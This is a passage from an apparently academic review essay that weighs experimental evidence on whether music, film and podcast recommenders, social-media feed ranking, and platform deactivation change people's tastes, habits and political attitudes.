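Datta and colleagues report that after joining Spotify, people typically replayed a new song less than before but played their best discoveries more. This fits the explanation that people had better information about music, because we would expect the same result if their tastes stayed fixed and they sampled more. Suppose one new song in ten becomes a favourite. Someone who tries five new songs in a month has a 41% chance of finding at least one, and someone who tries 20 has an 88% chance. The person who tries 20 will abandon most of them but end up with better favourites, even though her taste hasn't changed. But a person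 whose taste was changing might also try many songs and settle on a few, so the result doesn't rule out a change of taste.

The MovieLens experiment by Aridor and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether recommendations inform people's opinions of films. The researchers asked users how sure they were of the ratings they expected to give. They asked about some of the films again at the next visit, to see whether recommending a film in the meantime had changed what people thought of it.

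On average it had no detectable effect on either the expected rating or how sure people were. Users shifted toward the site's prediction for films they had been unsure about, but the estimates imply a move of only about 0.055 of a star, even for someone who had been as unsure as the scale allowed.

The 0.055-star rise in expected quality is too small to explain much extra viewing. In the same data, each additional star of expected quality was associated with a roughly one percentage point higher chance of watching the film, so this rise would add less than 0.06 points. The accompanying gain in certainty would add about 0.05. Recommending a film raised the chance of watching it by 1.2 to 1.8 points in the comparable estimates, so the changes in belief that the surveys recorded would account for less than a tenth of the effect.

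The surveys probably understate how much beliefs changed. If a recommendation impressed someone so much that she watched the film before her next visit, the site could no longer ask what she expected of it, so the comparison left out the people whose expectations changed most. Recommendations also raised the share of films whose details page a user opened, from 1.2% to 5.7%, and people who opened the page changed their expectations more. Information may therefore matter more than this arithmetic suggests, but convenience could still explain much of the effect, because a recommended film sat in the top row of the home page, one click from its trailer, while a film in the survey was a poster that users couldn't click on.

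The experiment can't identify a change of taste, because Aridor and colleagues assume in their model that tastes are fixed. In the model, people don't fully know which qualities they enjoy in films and learn by watching, so any change in their expectations counts as learning. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, a 2024 paper, describes a way for any platform to collect such expectations before people choose. This would help separate the effects of information from those of convenience on other services, but it couldn't identify a change of taste either.

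The model does show how someone's choices could narrow without any change in taste. Aridor and colleagues found that people were less likely to watch a film when they were unsure how good it would be, and found evidence that watching one film made people surer about similar ones. Suppose a user watches a Korean thriller because the site recommended it. She can now better judge whether she would like other Korean thrillers, so choosing one is less risky than trying a Brazilian comedy. After a year, Korean thrillers may make up half her viewing, although she would have enjoyed the comedies just as much.

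To detect a change of taste, researchers would have to ask people about things they already knew, as Cosley and colleagues did when they asked MovieLens users to rate films a second time. Someone who has only discovered Korean thrillers should give the films she saw years ago the same ratings as before. If she now thinks less of comedies she used to love, and no prediction is on the screen to influence her, learning about unseen films can't explain the change. Her memory of the comedies could have faded, but a control group's would have too.

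### When the recommendations stop

If recommendations only save people effort, people should return to their earlier choices once the recommendations are removed. If people have learned something or their tastes have changed, at least part of the shift in their choices should last. Among these studies, only the podcast experiment comes close to testing this.

Holtz and colleagues followed both groups for about two and a half months after the experiment ended. The differences between the groups in how much people listened, how varied their listening was and how much listeners differed from one another all shrank quickly, and some disappeared. This was true whether plays started on the home screen or elsewhere in the app. They conclude that a short period of personalised recommendations didn't affect long-term listening.

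Part of that decline would have happened anyway. Spotify briefly removed the podcast row when the experiment ended, then in late May brought it back for everybody, personalised and lower on the page. From then on, the control group was getting the treatment too, so the two groups ought to have become more alike. Only the first few weeks after the experiment come close to a test of what people choose without the row. The experiment also lasted just two weeks, and most people played no podcasts during it, so they had very little exposure that could have changed their tastes.

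During the experiment, people with the personalised row also played 10.5% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search and their own library. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations might therefore affect people's preferences. But Spotify hid the row as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so anyone who wanted the next episode had to find it some other way. Much of the increase could be people going back for a second episode of a show they had found in the row. That would also explain why the effect was much larger on the home screen, at 55.8%.

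An experiment on a news website by Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) is harder to explain this way. Holtz and colleagues report that personalising part of the site narrowed what individuals read, and that the narrowing spread to sections that weren't personalised. Readers may have learned which topics interested them, or come to care more about those topics.

The strongest support here for the minimal effects view comes from the podcast follow-up and the stability of people's range on Spotify. The gap between Spotify's picks and listeners' own also fits this view easily, if people go to each for different things. But recommendations did have a large effect on consumption while they were there, since the podcast experiment randomised them and plays rose by more than a quarter.

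"Narrower" has no single meaning, which supports the measurement-limits view. In one podcast experiment, individual diversity fell by 11.5% or rose by 21%, depending on whether the analysis included people who never listened. Citing either figure as the effect of personalisation on taste also assumes that one or two podcasts in a fortnight show what somebody likes.

The most useful result for the cumulative influence view is that watching one film makes people surer about similar ones, so each choice makes the next similar choice more likely. A two-week experiment would mostly miss this effect. In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, individual diversity fell over time as the recommender kept retraining. But the listeners Datta and colleagues followed for longest were still playing a wider range of music more than half a year after joining Spotify.

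## What happens when a social feed's ranking is switched on or off

Social networks used to show people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Most now rank posts by predicted engagement and mix in posts from other accounts, but they can still produce the chronological feed. Researchers can therefore give that feed to a random group of users and compare their political views with other users' some weeks later. In the largest of these experiments, turning the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on users' political views, but turning it on for X users moved their views to the right.

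### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a set of experiments. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. To study the effect of ranking, Andrew Guess and colleagues enrolled about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and moved some of them from the ranked feed to a chronological one for about three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

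Those people spent much less time on the platforms, and the political content they saw changed substantially. But Milli and colleagues note that surveys between two weeks and three months after the study began found no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly someone feels toward her own party and toward the other one. The study also found no detectable change in other political attitudes.

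Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranking but changed what it favoured. They first found that the median American user got 50.4% of what they saw on Facebook from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. They then ran an experiment with 23,377 volunteers. For a random half, Facebook moved everything from like-minded sources as far down the feed as it could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. Over three months, like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, an average of 92 views a day, compared with 53.7% and 143 views a day in the control group.

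Nyhan and colleagues chose in advance eight attitudes to test, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the data ruled out an effect of 0.12 SD or more on any of them. They also checked whether some people reacted more than others, such as those with extreme views or little digital literacy, but none of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant.

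The small amount of politics on Facebook might explain these estimates, which are too precise for small samples to be the reason. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and for the median user 55% of those came from like-minded sources. Someone who sees 267 posts a day would therefore see very roughly ten political posts from her own side, and a cut of a third would remove about three. The cut also reduced uncivil posts by only about one a day. Users partly offset the cut by becoming more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

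Another experiment in the set removed reshared posts from people's feeds. According to the science news site Scimex, this cut the political news they saw by more than half and left them knowing less about the news, but did not significantly affect polarization.

### A control group whose feed kept changing

An experiment on a feed's ranking needs the ranking to stay the same throughout. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook's ranking changed during the experiment by Guess and colleagues. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. These altered the feed that Guess and colleagues used as their control, and their paper didn't report them.

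Guess and colleagues found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so Facebook's ranking appears to reduce misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues, using other data from Meta, found that the untrustworthy share of news views across Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes caused all of that fall and applied throughout the experiment, the usual ranked feed would have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The true reduction is probably between 22% and 41%, because the fall began around election day, almost six weeks into the experiment.

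Guess and colleagues replied in a letter. Their original paper had already warned that the results might have differed under another ranking system. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly announced that it changed its algorithm in that period. He added that the researchers hadn't discussed the change widely, according to Courthouse News.

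The objection is serious for the finding on misinformation but weaker for the finding on attitudes. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which makes it about 69% higher in the chronological feed. People on the chronological feed saw that higher share for three months, and their attitudes still didn't detectably change. A somewhat smaller difference seems unlikely to have changed them more. The objection is also weaker for the like-minded sources experiment, because the emergency changes affected both of its groups. Still, nobody tested the feed Facebook ran in an ordinary month.

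Facebook has also changed its ranking since 2020, so the 2020 results describe an older version of the feed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, a 2025 paper covering 40 news organisations, found that reactions to their posts fell by 78% over those years while reactions to other pages rose.

### Switching the ranking on at X

The chronological-feed experiment at Meta only tested turning the ranking off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested turning it on, which they could do because X in 2023 let users choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. They worked without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users, 76% of whom were on the ranked feed, the default, and 24% on the chronological one. The researchers paid each person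 to use one of the two feeds, picked at random, for seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the study's two surveys.

The experiment therefore compares people who switched feeds with people who kept the feed they started on. Some who started on the chronological feed switched the ranking on, and some who started on the ranked feed switched it off. The table shows the average answers at the end. The policy priorities score measures how highly a person prioritized issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration, inflation and crime.

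| Outcome | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched ranking on | Started ranked, stayed | Started ranked, switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| People in the group | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |

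Slightly fewer people in each group answered the question about Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president.

Switching the ranking on raised the first two outcomes by 4.7 and 5.5 percentage points, and negative views of Zelensky by 7.4 points. An index combining all the questions on policy and current news moved 0.12 SD to the right (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). None of these outcomes changed significantly among people who switched the ranking off.

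The two effects probably differ, though a significant result in one group and none in the other isn't enough to show it. If the ranking worked equally in both directions, switching it off should have moved the index about 0.12 SD to the left. The estimate was 0.02 SD to the right, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04, in a group three times as large. The people who switched the ranking on also ended up close to those who had used it all along, as we would expect if the ranked feed had moved the long-term users earlier and the shift had lasted. But people chose their original feeds, so the gap between the first and third columns could also reflect differences between the people who chose each feed.

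Neither switching the ranking on nor switching it off affected partisanship or affective polarization, with estimates within 0.005 standard deviations of zero. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which might take far longer than seven weeks to change.

### The accounts people kept following

To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues looked at what each feed contained. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts under each setting. Posts by news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the ranked one, while posts by political activists made up 21.5% and 27.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% in the chronological feed to 17.1% in the ranked one, and the share of liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%.

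After a feed's ranking is turned off, users still follow the accounts they found through it. Suppose a woman switches to the ranked feed, sees a conservative activist she has never heard of, and follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts she follows.

The evidence for this is of mixed quality. Among people who started on the chronological feed and let the researchers see whom they followed, 11.7% of those who switched the ranking on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the gap is about ten people.

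The extension data provide a better test. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts in people's *chronological* feeds was 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. They would keep seeing these posts if they turned the ranking off. Again, only a minority of participants supplied the data.

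Nobody in the experiment switched the ranking on and then off, so the researchers inferred the lasting effect from a different group of people, who had been using the ranked feed for unknown lengths of time. They also didn't test whether following the accounts changed anyone's opinion. The share of people with a negative view of Zelensky rose by twice as many percentage points as the share who followed any conservative account, which suggests that much of the shift came from the ranked posts themselves. Following accounts may still explain why a shift lasts.

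Another possible explanation is that people kept their opinions because they saw no opposing arguments in the new feed. Switching the ranking off didn't fully reverse the changes that switching it on had made to what people saw. It brought back posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets, but it didn't significantly reduce the share of conservative content.

### What the asymmetry does to the Meta results

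Nearly all the people in Meta's experiments had used a ranked feed for years. If a ranking's effects persist after someone turns it off, turning it off for three months would show no change whether the ranking had polarized people a lot or not at all. The null results are therefore good evidence that a platform can't quickly undo polarization by removing its ranking, but poor evidence that the ranking never contributed to it.

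Nyhan and colleagues had foreseen part of this. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they warned that an increase might do more harm than a reduction does good. They also said their design couldn't capture the effects of years of earlier use. However, they found no sign that the results differed by how long someone had been on Facebook. People who joined recently should have had less time to follow accounts that the ranking had suggested, so this exploratory check is weak evidence against the idea that earlier use had already done the damage.

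The X result can't show what happened on Facebook either. It offers one possible explanation for the null results, but someone would still have to show that switching Facebook's ranking on changes people's opinions.

### How firm the X result is

The estimated effects of switching ranking on come from 1,206 people who had been using X's unranked feed, which isn't the default. They were older, better educated and more likely to be white than participants who started on the ranked feed, and they used X more, often for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample so that the two starting groups matched on such characteristics, and the results held. They acknowledge that people who want control over their feeds may also react differently to losing it. Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, so many of these people had probably seen a ranked feed before and left it, and the experiment doesn't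 quite measure the effect of seeing one for the first time.

The participants were volunteers from a survey panel, with an average age of 50; 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, so a panel with a different political mix would probably have shown a different average effect. About 22% of participants dropped out before the final survey, at almost the same rate for both assigned feeds, and the researchers' checks suggest that dropouts don't explain the results.

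The number of outcomes also matters, because testing enough of them will produce some significant results by chance. Gauthier and colleagues grouped their questions into seven measures, including the overall index, and tested each for both switches. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.7 significant results in 14 tests. They got five, all from switching the ranking on, though four of these overlap because the index combines the other three. The index's p-value of 0.004 just misses the threshold set by the strictest correction for 14 tests (0.05 ÷ 14, or 0.0036). That correction is too harsh for measures that overlap this much, so the shift is probably real. The evidence for the individual figures of 4.7 and 5.5 points is weaker, with p-values just above 0.02.

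Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that they hadn't expected the effects to run in only one direction, which is a good reason to want a replication before relying on that result. An earlier, smaller experiment, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), gave each participant a week on each of X's feeds. The news people saw changed quickly, but their attitudes stayed largely the same. A week may be too short to shift them, or the effect may be too small to detect in that sample.

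### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a whole ranking on or off changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) varied only people's exposure to hostile political posts. A browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and sent it to a language model, which scored every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what people saw.

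The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each took part in one of two experiments in the summer of 2024. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a week, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added about 11 more hostile posts a day. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed. The researchers then asked people how warmly they felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

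People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both intervals only just exclude zero (the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06), but a fluke is less likely because two separate experiments found opposite effects, as the researchers had predicted. Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so they were probably not answering to please the researchers. The extension also reduced the anger and sadness people reported when asked within the feed, but not in a survey a day after the experiment ended. The change in warmth did appear in that survey, but a survey so soon afterward doesn't show how long the change lasted.

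This experiment seems to contradict Nyhan and colleagues, who found no effect on the same attitude with almost 20 times as many people. But they removed only about one uncivil post a day, while Piccardi and colleagues pushed down an average of 85 hostile posts a day (median 22) and recruited only people whose feeds contained enough political content. A feed dominated by like-minded sources can also contain little contempt for the other side.

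Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, took the method further, studying 9,386 people over six months on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. For example, one ranked posts higher if they showed compassion or curiosity, and another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value. Across all five combined, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other fell by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly.

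Stray and colleagues report this as a reduction in polarization, while Nyhan and colleagues describe estimates of up to 0.03 SD as near zero. Both descriptions are fair, and much of the apparent conflict between these experiments disappears when their numbers are compared. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because their extension didn't work on phones and users had no reason to adapt their posts to it. But their sample included only people who kept the extension for at least a week, a little over half of those who installed it.

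### Why Facebook and X came out differently

The cumulative influence view is compatible with every null result from Meta. On this view, Facebook's users had already changed by 2020, the accounts they followed kept them from changing back, and X only looks different because Gauthier and colleagues found some people whose ranking they could switch on. If the view is right, experiments on individual readers would also miss any effect ranking has on the supply of posts.

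People who hold the minimal effects view point to how much politics each platform carries. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, compared with 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. The two figures come from different classifiers, but a difference in method is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Even on X, seven weeks of ranked posts did not change party loyalties, and mainly influenced people who already leaned toward the message. X's ranking also favoured one side, as it had under the previous owners. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used nearly two million accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed, and found that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. A ranking that favoured neither side might not have changed average opinion.

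This seems to better explain why opinions changed on X, while persistence better explains why they didn't change back. Both could be true, and timing could matter as well. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated the switch to a chronological feed month by month, and engagement rose instead of falling in about a third of the months.

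On the measurement-limits view, the platforms are hard to compare because the surveys measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues asked about Trump's legal troubles and the war while both were in the news and people were still using their assigned feeds. The answers may reflect whatever the feed had brought to mind that week, although people also followed new accounts, which suggests a more lasting change too. Nyhan and colleagues scored how closely people's positions on issues matched their own side's. If a feed moved everyone 0.1 SD to the right, conservatives would score as more consistent and liberals as less consistent, so the average effect could be zero in a sample with equal numbers of each.

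## What people want after weeks away from social media

In experiments that change a feed's ranking, users stay on the platform and keep the accounts they already follow. Other researchers have paid people to leave a platform for a few weeks to see how their moods and opinions change. These experiments can also show how much people want to go back.

### Naming a price for leaving

The experimenter first asks for each user's *valuation* of the platform, the least money she would accept to stay off it for, say, four weeks. Suppose Leah's valuation of Facebook is $80. To encourage her to answer truthfully, the experimenter can draw an offer at random and pay her that amount to leave only if it is at least as high as her answer. If she says $120 and the offer is $100, she misses a deal she would have liked. If she says $50 and the offer is $60, she has to leave for less than Facebook is worth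 to her. Her answer affects whether she gets the offer but not its size, so she does best by telling the truth.

The experimenter takes the people whose price they can afford and randomly assigns them either to leave the platform or to keep using it as the control group. The experimenter checks whether the first group stays away, then gives everyone the same survey and asks for their price again. If the people who left now want $70 on average and the control group still wants $80, the weeks away lowered their valuation by $10. After the payments stop, the experimenter can also measure how much each group uses the platform.

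Asking people their price for leaving also excludes those who want the platform most, because someone who wouldn't leave for less than $1,000 never enters the experiment.

### Facebook before the 2018 midterms

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They showed recruitment advertisements to 1.9 million users and randomised 2,897 people. People who deactivated spent less time online and more time with friends and family and watching television alone. They knew less about the news and reported greater well-being.

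Their political views also became less polarized. Issue polarization, or how far people's positions on issues follow their own party's, fell by 0.10 SD. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

After the experiment, the people who had left Facebook used it much less than the control group, and they wanted less money to leave again. Economists often estimate the benefit of a free service from how much money people would need to give it up. Allcott and colleagues conclude that this method may overstate the benefit, because people ask for less after going without the service.

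Leah's price might have fallen because she missed Facebook less than she expected. In that case, she wants the same things as before but has learned that Facebook matters less to them than she thought. The month away might also have weakened her wish to use it. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking for her price a third time, several months after her return. Her price should stay low if she learned something, but climb back as she resumes daily use if the wish had only weakened.

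### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger version, run two years later with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users as part of Meta's collaboration with academics. The researchers paid a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off for the six weeks before election day. They paid the others $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that the study would feel similar to both groups. This makes people in one group less likely to drop out or guess what the researchers hope to hear. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

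During those five weeks, 15 to 20% of the people paid to stay away used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers adjusted for these lapses, so their estimates describe the effect of staying off completely.

Leaving had little effect on most political attitudes. The data ruled out effects larger than 0.04 SD on issue polarization and belief in the legitimacy of the election on either platform, and a change in turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points. Political participation fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. People who left Facebook were also 0.098 SD worse at telling real recent news events from invented ones.

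The result for affective polarization is less clear. Polarization fell by 0.031 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.030 SD among those who left Instagram. Neither estimate was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. But the two similar estimates came from separate samples, and averaging them gives an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.05 SD, which excludes zero. This is a lenient test, because nobody planned it before seeing the results, but Stray and colleagues found an effect of similar size, 0.027 SD, when they re-ranked feeds.

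Supporters of the minimal effects view would call a fall of 0.03 SD negligible. Supporters of the cumulative influence view could reply that it would undo about a year and a half of growth in affective polarization, which has risen by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. That comparison assumes that the effect lasts and would be similar if everybody left, and the experiment tested neither assumption.

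Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Donald Trump. The estimated effect is the same as if 1.3% of his voters had switched to Joe Biden, but it narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect on votes.

### Mood, and what people did instead

Participants in the same experiment reported, before and after it, how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) combines the three answers into one score. The score improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among people who left Instagram, though the Instagram result wasn't significant after correction for multiple outcomes. Averaged across the platforms and questions, the improvement is equivalent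 to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 SD on average.

The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD. The researchers hadn't planned to look at that group separately, so the result needs replication.

De Quidt and colleagues estimate that people's wish to please an experimenter can add 0.13 SD, which is larger than these effects. The control group also left for a week, which probably removes much of this problem. But people who had just spent six weeks off Instagram could easily guess that the researchers wanted to know whether they felt better.

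The researchers also used standard methods to estimate the effect from correlations in the same data, such as those between people's use and their mood. These estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, so a researcher couldn't have corrected for self-selection by assuming that it exaggerates the harm.

Some participants let the researchers record the apps they used. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent all of the 20 minutes a day they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and similar apps, several of which also have recommenders. If someone's opinions don't change when she replaces one ranked feed with another, we learn little about how ranked feeds affect opinions.

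Deactivation also removes several things at once. Someone who leaves Facebook stops seeing its ranking, her cousins' photographs and the news links her friends post. If she then feels happier or knows less about the news, the loss of any of these could be the reason. Deactivation experiments can therefore estimate only the effect of the whole platform. Experiments that change the ranking while people stay on the platform can isolate the ranking's effect.

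Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the experiment, and fewer than 1% completed it. The sample was more liberal and more engaged in civic life than Facebook users generally. Weighting can correct for differences like these but not for unrecorded ones. For example, people who already suspected they would be better off without Facebook may have been the most willing to accept $150 to leave it.

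### A week off Facebook in Bosnia

In the American experiments, time away tended to reduce hostility or leave it unchanged. For *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues studied Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs fought a war in the 1990s. They asked Facebook users to stay off for one week in July 2019, around the annual remembrance of the genocide, when people are especially aware of their ethnic identity. Those who left reported lower regard for other ethnic groups than those who stayed, though the researchers had expected a result similar to the American ones.

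In explaining the result, Nejla Asimovic told the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics that leaving social media is no cure-all, especially where people have little positive contact with other groups offline. A Serb in a mostly Serb town may meet hardly any Bosniaks except on Facebook. If she spends the week of the remembrance off Facebook and with her neighbours, she may hear only one account of the war.

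This explanation is plausible, but the finding itself is fragile. The advertisements reached 365,599 people, of whom the researchers randomised 556, and Tech Policy Press puts the final sample at about 350. Three of the researchers repeated the experiment in Cyprus, which is also ethnically divided, and couldn't reproduce the main effect (*Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting*, Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023). The Bosnian result may have been a fluke, or it may depend on that week and that country. Either way, the effect of leaving Facebook on Americans' opinions may not hold in other countries.

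### Habits and self-control

In the 2020 experiment, people who had stayed away for six weeks still used the platforms less after the payments ended. From then until the end of December, almost two months, they spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the control groups.

Habit formation could explain this. A product is habit-forming if using it today makes people want to use it more tomorrow. Suppose Leah's average daily Facebook use each week is 30 minutes plus half of her average the week before. She settles at 60 minutes a day, since 30 plus half of 60 is 60. After a month away, she uses Facebook for 30 minutes a day in her first week back, then 45, then 52.5. Over the first eight weeks back, her use averages about 12% below normal. If habit alone explains the 23% drop on Facebook, people's habits return more slowly than in this example.

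Learning might also have played a part. People who left Facebook came to trust the political information on it slightly less (by 0.040 SD), and those who left Instagram also came to trust political information there slightly less. The researchers suggest that time away may have made users more aware of how much inaccurate information they had been seeing.

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to use social media less for a limited time. People kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their use depended partly on habit. This is better evidence of habit than the deactivation experiments provide, because people who cut back learn less about life without a platform than people who leave.

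A habit isn't necessarily a problem. Someone who takes up running may want to run more each month and be glad of it. A self-control problem means using more of something than you would have chosen in advance. Leah might decide at breakfast to spend 20 minutes on Instagram that evening, and then spend an hour. She can have this problem without a habit if the temptation is equally strong every evening, however much she used Instagram the day before.

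To measure self-control problems separately, Allcott and colleagues let people set limits on their own future screen time. People who expect to stop when they now think they should don't need a limit. The limits reduced use substantially, which suggests that many people wanted to use social media less than they otherwise would have.

The researchers then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on the model's assumption that the choice Leah makes at breakfast is what she really wants and the hour in the evening is a mistake. That is reasonable if she regrets the hour, but people are sometimes happy to have broken a strict plan.

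Habit formation and self-control problems can make each other worse. If Leah gives in on Monday, the habit makes the temptation stronger on Tuesday. She could partly prevent this by cutting back now, but Allcott and colleagues found signs that people pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. A Brookings policy brief on the experiment (2026) concludes that habit formation worsens self-control problems over time.

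### Paying for everyone to leave

All these experiments remove one person from social media while her friends stay. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed on. They also asked how much each student would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone on campus to leave, including that student.

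A brief on the 2023 working paper *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that users would need to be paid $59 to leave TikTok on their own and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would pay $28 to have everyone leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

It seems contradictory to demand money for giving up TikTok and also offer money to get rid of it. Suppose one student, Maya, has both of the TikTok valuations, and count a month in which nobody has TikTok as worth $0 to her:

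- A month when everyone uses TikTok, including Maya, is worth −$28, because she would pay $28 to avoid it.
- A month when everyone except Maya uses it is worth −$28 − $59 = −$87, because she would need another $59 to accept it.

Maya is worse off with TikTok on campus whether she uses it or not, but she loses less by using it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *product market trap* for a product that many people feel pressured to use because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist. The working paper estimates that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if that platform didn't exist.

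The usual method of valuing a service would count Maya's $59 as a benefit because it takes everyone else's use as given. It leaves out the harm to people who don't use the service while others do. The deactivation experiments also took other people's use as given. Mood improved by 0.060 SD when people left Facebook while their friends were still on it, and the improvement might be larger or smaller if friends left together.

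The students were answering an unfamiliar question, and some may have offered money because they think TikTok is bad for the campus, even if they enjoy it. Students are also more likely than most adults to have nearly all their friends on the same apps, so the trap may be weaker for other people. The trap doesn't require anyone's tastes to change. Maya could have felt the same way about short videos all her life and still spend two hours a day on TikTok because her friends use it.

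### Whether a habit is a preference

If a preference is what a person would choose, it is hard to say whether a habit is a preference. Leah's habit affects what she chooses every evening, but she may have chosen differently at breakfast.

People who hold the cumulative influence view could treat habit as their best case. Abelson said such arguments need a process by which small effects build up, and habit is one that works without changing anyone's opinions. Courts have begun to take a similar claim seriously. According to Brookings, the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The experiments support the claim that social media is habit-forming, but they don't show which feature is responsible, such as the ranking, the notifications or the friends.

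On the minimal effects view, a wish that comes back after six weeks away is a preference like any other. People formed habits around newspapers and radio too. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues in *Every day we vote our clicks we value Facebook* that people benefit greatly from Facebook because they value it but pay nothing for it. The minimal effects view fits the tiny changes in political attitudes well. But the valuations support it less than they seem to, because they fell after people tried living without Facebook, and because Maya's $59 is partly compensation for being left out.

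These results are easiest to explain on the measurement-limits view. The same student would pay to keep TikTok or pay to abolish it, depending on the question, and the same Facebook user names a lower price in November than in September. Each answer could be honest, but which one a researcher reports as the person's preference depends on the alternatives the researcher chose to offer and when they chose to ask.

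The self-imposed limits offer a practical way to separate habit from preference by asking people in advance how much they want to use something. If Leah decides at breakfast to spend an hour on Instagram that evening and then does, it is hard to argue that she doesn't want to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's estimate implies that about 69% of social media use would match what people choose in advance. But years of daily use may have produced even a wish she approves of, and paying her to stay away for six weeks is unlikely to undo that.

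## Whether slanted search results and chatbots change political choices

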